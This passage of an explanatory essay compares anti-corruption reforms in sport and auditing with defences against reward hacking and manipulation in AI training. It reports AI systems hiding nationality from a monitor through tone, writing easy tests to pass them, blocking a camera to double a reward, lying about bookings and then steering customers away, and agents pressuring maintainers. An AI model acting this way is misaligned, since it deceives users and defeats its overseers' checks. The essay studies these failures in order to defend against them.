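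Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. As 3ie describes it, the approved scheme has no bonus for accuracy. J-PAL says software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which factory. J-PAL gives no measurement of the statewide scheme's effect, which may differ from that of a closely supervised trial.

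India's national government has since adopted random allocation too, in rules published in August 2025 (summarised by TaxTMI). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Random assignment in Italian town halls

Italy made a similar change to local government auditing. Mayors used to appoint their own towns' auditors, but in 2011 the state began assigning auditors at random. Towns joined the new system at different times, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet.

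Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more in taxes. Finances improved most where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat, because better finances don't show that the audit reports became more honest. But the reform was national and permanent, which makes it less likely that random assignment works only under researchers' supervision.

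Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that choosing judges at random can have a drawback. A randomly chosen auditor may know less about how the town works than a friendly one the mayor would have picked.

### Football kept its designators

The same trade-off is the usual argument against choosing football referees by lot. A federation wants its best referee for the match that decides the title, and a lottery might assign a beginner.

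Italy has tried two kinds of draw for assigning referees. Serie A used a fully random draw in 1984–85, the season Verona won its only championship. One season is too little evidence to tell whether the draw made a difference, though Italian fans still enjoy the coincidence. In the later version, used during the season at the centre of Calciopoli, the designators chose the names that went into each draw.

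That detail largely defeats the purpose of the draw. In the earlier example of five honest referees, a club's chance of winning was between 46% and 54%, depending on which of them refereed the match. A fair draw gives an average of 50%. If the club can get the two least favourable names left out, the average rises to 52%. This is half the gain it would get from choosing the referee itself, even though the draw is honest. In Gujarat, by contrast, every certified auditor could apply for the randomly assigned work.

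Italy had already dropped the draw for referees when the scandal broke in 2006. The federation then replaced the people in charge of refereeing but still let a designator choose the referees. Calcio News 24's *Inchiesta arbitri, Rocchi ai pm* (2026) reports that Gianluca Rocchi, the designator until April 2026, told prosecutors that nobody had ever asked him for a particular referee. The cases against him have closed without proof to the contrary. But the reform left the federation with no routine way to check such a statement, and the public had to wait for a criminal investigation.

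A federation could keep most of the benefit of expertise by grading its referees in advance, publishing the grades, and drawing at random from everyone qualified for each match. A designator could still manipulate the grades, but would have to do it months earlier and in public.

### Basketball after the Pedowitz report

The NBA's response to the Donaghy scandal dealt with several parts of the model at once. The league began announcing referees' names on the morning of a game instead of shortly before the start. This made inside knowledge of who would officiate, which Donaghy said he had relied on, nearly worthless. It did not reduce the value of a biased call.

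Lawrence Pedowitz's October 2008 report, which followed a 14-month investigation, recommended an anonymous hotline for concerns about gambling and the integrity of games. According to The Honolulu Advertiser, he also wanted the league to show both teams any complaint it received about a referee. This is a sensible answer to improper persuasion because a coach can still argue that a referee misses fouls, but the opposing coach can reply.

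RealGM's *Pedowitz Report Released* reports that Pedowitz also called for closer monitoring of games for suspicious activity and a reorganisation of how the NBA managed its referees. The league also relaxed its gambling rules to allow, for example, a bet with friends on the golf course. Nearly every referee had broken the old rules, according to NYU Law's *Pedowitz '72 concludes NBA referee gambling investigation*. Because the new rules forbid less, a breach of them is more likely to be serious.

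Nobody has published a measure of how much these changes reduced corruption. No second case like Donaghy's has emerged, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because Donaghy bet for more than three years before the FBI came across him. People also probably have more to gain from pressuring referees now, because the US Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018. League staff responsible for preventing gambling offences told Front Office Sports that some risk remains, and others in the industry thought another scandal was possible or even likely.

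A hotline might be the most useful reform. Fellow referees reported Robert Hoyzer, and a former linesman reported the alleged interference by Rocchi. Colleagues notice things that a statistical test would miss, such as a referee's sudden interest in another referee's match. But they need to believe that reporting is safe, and figure skating gave its judges little reason to believe this when it suspended one who had taped a colleague proposing to trade votes.

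Seven European countries worked on this problem in a project called MotivAction. According to the Council of Europe's *Activity report of the Macolin Community*, the project's advice includes anonymous reporting websites, a person in each club to collect testimony, and laws against retaliation. The report lists what the project produced but not how many people have used the reporting channels.

### Watching the betting markets

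After the Hoyzer case, the German football federation hired a company to look for unusual movements in betting odds. Such monitoring can work well because a gambler must bet to profit from a fix, and he is easiest to detect when he does. In 2024 the NBA banned the Toronto player Jontay Porter for life after licensed bookmakers and a monitoring firm reported suspicious bets on his performance.

Ante Sapina, the gambler who had paid Hoyzer, went back to fixing matches after serving his sentence, despite the new monitoring. He got round it by putting much of the money through bookmakers in Asia. Police caught him again in 2009 in an inquiry that relied on tapped phones, and a court in Bochum sentenced him to five and a half years in 2011. He admitted paying a referee €40,000 to arrange two goals in the second half of a World Cup qualifier between Liechtenstein and Finland.

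Monitoring also depends on people acting on warnings. Oddset says it warned the German federation about Hoyzer's cup match in Paderborn. If it did, somebody had detected the fix, but the p in the model stayed close to zero because nobody acted.

Monitoring betting odds can't catch a club that pays referees without betting, and small bets on minor events are difficult to catch. The Council of Europe wants governments and bookmakers to stop taking bets on things that one person can easily arrange, such as a particular free kick. This would reduce the gain from pressure rather than detect it, and would be hard to evade except by moving to an illegal site. The Council says the main promoters of such bets are aggressive bookmakers, some of them illegal.

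### An independent body in tennis

Governing bodies have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own sports, because every case they uncover damages the sport they sell. Tennis's governing bodies created an integrity unit in 2008 and replaced it in 2021 with the International Tennis Integrity Agency. The agency decides for itself whom to investigate, although the organisations that run professional tennis still fund it.

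At small tennis tournaments, the umpire enters each point on a tablet, and bookmakers receive the score almost at once. Some umpires took bribes to delay entering scores, which let gamblers bet on points that had already finished. An integrity unit can ban those umpires, but it may be better to stop selling live scores from tournaments where the umpire earns very little and hardly anyone is watching.

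Independence should raise p, since an outside investigator has less reason to suppress a case, but it is difficult to say by how much. The agency publishes how many betting alerts it receives and how many people it punishes, and both figures would rise if it worked harder, whether or not corruption was rising.

### Video review

Football's rule-makers approved video review in 2018. It covers goals, penalties, straight red cards and mistaken identity, and video officials should step in only when the referee has made a clear and obvious error. Jochim Spitz and colleagues compared decisions in 2,195 matches across 13 countries and reported in 2021 that video review raised the accuracy of these decisions from about 92% to 98%.

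That removes roughly three quarters of the errors, but it doesn't show that referees are honest, because the remaining errors may favour whoever is paying. A bribed referee would also avoid clear errors if he could. He could still give the softer of two possible penalties, show more yellow cards to one team, or stop its attacks for minor fouls, and the video officials would have no reason to overrule him.

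Video review makes the crudest match-fixing harder. Hoyzer would have had to get his penalties past a second official with a replay, and his backer might have had to pay that person too. But the protection is much weaker if the same designator appoints both officials. The accusation that Rocchi banged on the window of the video booth concerned this weakness. He denied pressuring the officials inside, according to Zazoom Social News' *Inchiesta arbitri Rocchi si difende* (2026), and the case was dismissed. Recording everything said to the video officials, including by their boss, would be a cheap safeguard.

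### Turkey's law and the betting it did not stop

Turkey made match-fixing a specific crime in April 2011, with sentences of five to twelve years in prison. Police made dozens of arrests that summer, and in December parliament reduced the sentences to one to three years. The football federation's rules separately forbade referees to bet on football.

Fourteen years later, the federation found that 152 of its 571 active referees (about 27%) were betting. It found them by checking who held betting accounts, which suggests that nobody had been checking regularly.

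In the model, a harsh law might achieve little on its own because a deal can still go ahead if detection is unlikely enough. In the invented case, the two sides together stand to lose 800,000, and a deal is possible whenever the chance of detection is below 15%. If parliament tripled those losses, the threshold would fall to 5%, but the deal would still go ahead if the chance of detection were only 1%. To prevent it at that level of detection, penalties alone would have to reach 12 million, fifteen times the original figure.

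Turkey's case is weak evidence about whether its 2011 law deterred match-fixing. The law punished fixing, not betting, and none of the 152 referees appeared to have bet on his own match, so the law may have reduced fixing. The case is better evidence about betting bans. These are easy to announce, but to make one work, a federation has to compare its list of referees with bookmakers' records every season. Even then, it will miss a referee who, like Donaghy, bets through a friend.

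The federation has continued to investigate, and in October 2026 it provisionally suspended 448 current and former club officials over betting, including the president of Trabzonspor, one of Turkey's biggest clubs (Tupikova, 2026, *Turkish FA Suspends 448 Club Officials for Betting, Trabzonspor's President Among Them*).

Checks on betting accounts would not have uncovered the alleged manipulation of referees' careers. According to The Levant Files' *Turkey's Refereeing Chief Detained as Football Faces Fresh Scrutiny* (2026), the investigation into the alleged manipulation began with a complaint on 15 September 2025, and police detained the chairman of the referee board a year later. Blick's *Nouveau scandale d'arbitrage dans le football turc* (2026) reports that by 3 October 2026 he had appeared before a judge and been placed in detention. The allegations remain unproven.

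### The Macolin Convention

Fixers work across borders more easily than police do. In 2014 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted a treaty against the manipulation of sport, known as the Macolin Convention. Each member sets up a *national platform*, a group of police, prosecutors, sports bodies and bookmakers, and the platforms share warnings with one another. Under Article 7, members must stop people in sport from betting on competitions they are involved in.

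During the 2024 Paris Olympics, 24 national platforms monitored about a hundred events and shared nine notices of suspicious betting. This shows that the network operates, but nobody knows how many fixes it missed or discouraged.

The Macolin Convention's more obvious weakness is its membership. A deadlock in the European Union held up ratification, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Council of Europe calls for urgent adoption of convention against match fixing*. The treaty came into force only in September 2019, and Armenia became the 16th member in May 2026, as the Council of Europe's *Armenia ratifies the Macolin Convention* (2026) reports.

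Several countries with recent refereeing scandals are not parties to the convention. The list of parties in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions*, shows that Germany signed in 2014 and Turkey in 2022, but neither has ratified. Russia's signature has been suspended since 2022, and the Czech Republic isn't on the list. Italy and Spain have ratified, though Spain did so only in October 2024, long after Barcelona stopped paying Negreira.

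The treaty also covers some forms of pressure better than others. It defines manipulation as an attempt to improperly alter "the result or the course of a sports competition". A bribe for a penalty clearly qualifies, but paying to stay on good terms with a refereeing official might not if nobody can say which match the money was meant to affect. Italian prosecutors had the same difficulty with their own law.

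### More corruption or better detection

National platforms raised 773 alerts in 2024 and 1,137 in 2025, an increase of 47%. The Council of Europe calls the trend worrying but says new members and better detection might explain part of it.

A reform that reduces corruption can easily increase the number of cases that investigators find. Suppose that fixers corrupt 200 matches a year and investigators catch 10% of them, or 20. A new monitoring system then raises the detection rate to 30% and deters a quarter of the fixing, so investigators catch 45 of the remaining 150. The number of scandals has more than doubled even though corruption has fallen, and newspapers will probably report the increase as a crisis in the sport.

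The colour of an alert gives some indication of how strong the evidence is. Yellow means suspicion, orange means evidence of manipulation, and red means a clear case.

| Notice | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 285 | 563 | +278 |
| Orange | 322 | 418 | +96 |
| Red | 166 | 156 | −10 |
| Total | 773 | 1,137 | +364 |

About three quarters of the increase came from yellow notices, and the number of clear cases fell slightly. If fixing had grown by half, we would expect more red notices too. The increase looks more like the result of a larger network reporting weaker suspicions. But confirming a case can take months, so some of the yellow notices from late 2025 may still become red.

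The number of referees in Turkey known to bet went from almost none to 152 in a single autumn, but clearly they had not all started that autumn. Because bookmakers' records are dated, the federation could apply the same test to each earlier year and see whether betting among referees was growing, which a count of scandals could not show.

The cleanest solution is to check cases at random instead of waiting for something suspicious. In Gujarat, the colleges' repeat readings made it possible to estimate how often auditors lied without relying on complaints or confessions. A sports league could have reviewers judge a random sample of borderline decisions without telling them which side gamblers had backed, then check whether the referee's choices favoured that side. The league would have to pay for these reviews every season, even when it found nothing.

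## Defences for AI training and AI agents, and the limits of the comparison with sport

Random assignment in Gujarat kept factories from choosing who judged them. A chatbot doesn't choose its users, but it can gather information about them over months of conversation, and their ratings may then help to train it. The simplest defence is to have somebody else do the rating.

### Raters from outside the conversation

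Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2021 that perhaps one person should talk to the system and another should evaluate it. They proposed the idea in a sentence and didn't test it. Their reasoning was that people could teach a system not to manipulate by giving manipulative answers low scores, but only if the manipulation didn't affect the scoring.

Meta has since adopted a similar approach for commercial reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking, but found them too easy to game to use directly as a reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor scored flattery highly. Users also seldom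 rated useful clarifying questions, so it scored long answers above questions. Meta instead based its main reward on trained annotators' preferences and used the predictions only to help select training examples.

However, Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. An outside rater is less exposed to a system's charm, but she will still reward it if she is told to.

Evidence from Claude suggests that using an outside judge instead of users' ratings removes the incentive for answers that could weaken users' own judgement, but does not discourage such answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, generated 32 answers to each prompt, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Its choices did not much change how common the harmful answers were, whereas users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had favoured conversations of this kind. The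 comparison is rough because users rated whole conversations and the prompts were artificial.

An outside rater can still make honest mistakes. Wen's evaluators had no relationship with the model whose work they judged, but they approved many wrong answers.

She may also know less than the user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the right revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

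These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty, because the judge could call a tie and human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real problem had gone away. On answers with planted errors, where that test was much more reliable, the judge was right in 55% and 81% of cases. But a human outsider would presumably have some of the same trouble, since she doesn't know what the user was trying to do either. It seems sensible to show her the user's complaint as evidence and let her decide the score.

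### Rating after the outcome

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat is partly predicting that the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that people rate the assistant after they have seen the result. Waiting for real results would be slow, and some would be harmful, so a second model simulates them. The shopper decides what to buy, the second model simulates whether the product meets her needs, and then she rates the assistant. The second model doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't gain by misleading it, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

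In the main experiment, the assistant knew the details of three products and the user had to ask about them. The user scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when a 400 model would have done scored 0.8. A larger language model simulated the users and gave the ratings that trained the assistants. When it rated immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value to users fell. One assistant trained this way told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she wanted, when none of the three did.

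Liang and colleagues then tried the trained assistants on 200 real people, half of them with each version.

| Assistant trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Value to the user | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated both assistants about equally at the end of the chat, so a developer who collected only those ratings couldn't have told which one was misleading customers.

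This is the best result for any defence covered here, but the task suited it. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, while advice about a marriage or a career may take years to prove right or wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will be harder to simulate. Also, participants who didn't buy anything received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reveal whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

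Some people never discover that they were misled. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that had left them believing something false. They gave fewer than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, often because they already regretted it.

### Approving one step at a time

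Google DeepMind researchers object to feedback based on results, because it rewards whatever produced the result, including manoeuvres that no rater understood. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose an alternative whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's first action gets credit for every reward that follows it. Under MONA, the first action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it is likely to prove:

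ordinary credit for step 1 = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA credit for step 1 = r₁ + approval₁

The overseer considers the future effects of each step, so training favours plans whose steps make sense to her. In the earlier example, an assistant raises a user's later approval by 0.01 in each conversation. Ordinary training over the whole relationship would reward the assistant's behaviour in the first conversation for a thumbs-up in the fifteenth, but MONA wouldn't.

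One of the tests used invented loan applications. A Gemini model had to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without the forbidden information.

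In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it hadn't written.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as a compliment in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a system still gains by persuading the overseer that a step is promising. A system trained with MONA may also never learn an excellent plan that no overseer could have foreseen. Partly because of that drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, though agents have become much more capable since then.

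The approval must also not depend on later outcomes. When the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the outcome, the hidden nationality signals returned. This result is evidence against using simulated outcomes for long tasks, but weaker evidence against using them for a single piece of shopping advice, which gives the model little opportunity to carry out a plan. The two methods may suit different tasks.

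MONA's overseer in the experiments was also better informed than most real ones. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) stud,ies a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original results, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA and a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have had too little training to learn either behaviour.

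### More raters and planted questions

Asking several people for independent verdicts helps to separate quality from one person's taste. Meta had three annotators judge each pair of replies, then trained one reward model on the pairs they agreed about and another on a single annotator's label for each pair. Both models predicted the unanimous choices about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training, but neither seemed to have improved much when tested against single labels. Meta needed the extra raters to see that the training had worked, even though they hardly improved the training itself.

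Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though. Three people can all like the same flattering reply, and AI judges are even more prone to fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges assessed 1,000 items. All nine were wrong about 51 of them, when independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones,

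k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. If new judges were equally correlated with the old, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten other judges at 3.51, and finds that shared errors persist across different model families and styles of instruction.

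A developer can check raters of either kind by planting questions whose answers it knows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made theirs by damaging good answers in small ways. In one, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. Suppose each rater gets ten planted questions among their ordinary work, and the developer investigates anyone who gets four or more wrong. It would investigate about 83% of raters who are wrong half the time, and about 1% of raters who are wrong 10% of the time.

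Planted questions work badly where there is no right answer. When people checked the damaged answers, 92% of those to technical questions were wrong, but only 59% of those to creative writing requests were. The planted mistakes must also resemble the ones that training produces. A rater may spot every reversed condition and still miss the convincing errors of a model trained on her own verdicts. A bonus for accuracy, like the one Gujarat's auditors could earn, won't help a rater who can't see the mistake. Wen's evaluators earned more for correct verdicts but still approved wrong answers.

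Another precaution is to stop training early. In the invented example of ingratiating answers, quality peaked after about two dozen rounds and then declined. Meta saw something similar with the twelfth version of its chat model. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but real users became less engaged. Nie and colleagues concluded that later versions should keep that percentage below 65%. The limit is easy to apply, but Meta found it by monitoring engagement, which wouldn't have revealed a fault that users enjoyed.

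### Filters that led to subtler tricks

Williams and colleagues, whose experiments showed a model learning to exploit a few gullible users, also tested two common remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour barely declined. But its scores on standard safety tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

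The other remedy was an AI filter that removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to look for harm
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale, with everything above two discarded
- a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid

The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, they caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

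The most instructive case is the booking assistant, which, without a filter, learned to tell customers that a failed booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying and began to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers would have discovered a false confirmation at the airport, but those who gave up the trip never learned that the booking system was broken, so the discouragement might never have come to light.

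These were small models with simulated users, and GPT-4o-mini, which did the filtering, is weak by current standards. A better filter would probably catch the remark about the weather but might miss something else, so samples of both the conversations it passes and those it rejects are worth reading. Experiments with real people, such as those by Akbulut and colleagues, could also test whether a model's words change what people do, which a benchmark for toxic language can't.

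### Limits on agents that deal with reviewers

An agent that can write to reviewers, or about them, needs a different kind of limit. Its operator could let it reply only where a reviewer is already discussing its work, and hold any other text about an identifiable person until a human approves it. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun would have needed a human's approval to publish its attack on Scott Shambaugh. The rule has to be narrow, because a person approving fifty messages a day will stop reading them. Rathbun's operator was already telling the agent to answer maintainers without asking first.

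When an agent has a named operator, someone can be held responsible for what it does. In the bribery model, this raises both the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught. The name needn't be public, as long as the website that hosts the agent's account has verified it. An operator could also take up an agent's fair complaint under their own name, as the owner of the Wikipedia agent might have done when an editor insulted the agent.

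A written rule alone does little. Matplotlib already required a human to take responsibility for new code, and an agent with an anonymous operator submitted some anyway. GitHub could enforce such a rule when somebody opens an account, though a determined operator could give a false name, and the model Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer through fake accounts. Limits on new accounts would at least make it harder to press many maintainers at once. If each account could open only two requests in its first month, an operator who wanted to press 200 maintainers in that time would need 100 accounts. Nobody seems to have measured how well these limits work. Users can also remove any restrictions built into open-source agent software.

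### What carries over from refereeing

The case for separating the judge from the judged applies well to AI, because it doesn't depend on what is being judged. Just as a factory can't reward an auditor it doesn't choose, a chatbot can't befriend a rater it never meets. Separation removes a means of influence, whether the judged party would have used it deliberately or found it by chance in training.

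The sporting record is a less reliable guide to which defences catch the most cheating, because it includes only the cheating that somebody detected. Robert Hoyzer's colleagues reported him, but a referee whose colleagues were in on the scheme might never have been caught, so his case may make colleagues look like a better safeguard than they are. The maintainers known to have faced pressure from AI agents are a similarly skewed sample. The experiment in Gujarat therefore deserves more weight than any number of scandals.

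AI developers can run such experiments much more easily than a football league can. They could show one group of raters an answer that praises the user and another group the same answer without the praise, then compare the scores to estimate how much the praise affected them. A football league cannot replay a match without the crowd, although the matches played in empty stadiums in 2020 came close.

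Gamblers cannot bribe an AI judge with gifts, but when AI replaces human raters, a weakness in the judge affects every verdict it gives, whereas Hoyzer could manipulate only the matches he refereed. A developer that finds the weakness can correct it once and score everything again, which no federation can do with its referees. The developer also chooses the AI judge and might prefer a lenient one, so control over that choice matters as much as control over referee appointments did in Italian football.

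### Why penalties work differently in training

The comparison with sport is weakest on deterrence, because a penalty affects a model in training only by lowering the scores of answers that a monitor flags. Answers that use tricks the monitor misses keep their scores.

Suppose raters score honest answers 0.60 on average, answers with a blunt trick 0.90, and answers with a subtle trick 0.75. The monitor flags the blunt trick half the time but the subtle one only 2% of the time, the same rate at which it mistakenly flags honest answers. A flagged answer gets a penalty instead of its score.

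| Average score | No monitor | Penalty of −1 | Penalty of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Blunt trick | 0.90 | −0.05 | −4.55 |
| Subtle trick | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Either penalty eliminates the blunt trick, but neither makes honesty the best strategy. That would require a better monitor, because a larger penalty would still fall equally on honest answers and subtle tricks.

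Training is also good at finding subtle tricks. A gambler who tried hundreds of approaches on hundreds of referees would soon be reported to the police, but in training a failed attempt only earns a low score, and the next attempt follows at once. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

Their own loan experiment is poor evidence for this. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone, so the penalty can't have taught it to hide. The booking assistant is a better example, because it began discouraging customers when a filter stopped it from learning to lie.

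Penalties may matter more for agents that plan ahead. An agent that expected a ban for harassing a maintainer could take that into account, much as a club does. But it could also hide its identity, as dishonest people often do.

### Deterring the developer

Penalties can deter the company that trains a model even if they can't deter the model itself. If a regulator fined the company for releasing a manipulative assistant, the company would have a reason to pay for better raters, hold back a doubtful release or try training on simulated outcomes. On this argument, the comparison with sport works well enough as long as the penalties fall on developers. The argument is clearly right about the pressure that developers themselves put on testers and auditors, where people make the decisions and the bribery model applies.

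Fines are only a partial answer to faults that arise in training, because a developer has to find a fault before a fine can make it fix one. OpenAI's tests, for example, didn't detect how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was. A fine that applied only to faults a company knew about could even give it a reason not to look for them.

Commercial interest already leads companies to fix some faults. Meta changed its methods after the twelfth version because users were losing interest, without a regulator intervening. But a company that fixes a fault users enjoy may lose business to one that doesn't, so the penalty for such faults has to come from outside, and the White House Accord provides none. A regulator that wanted to impose one would also need its own raters to test a random sample of conversations, because neither the company's sales figures nor its users' complaints would reveal the problem.
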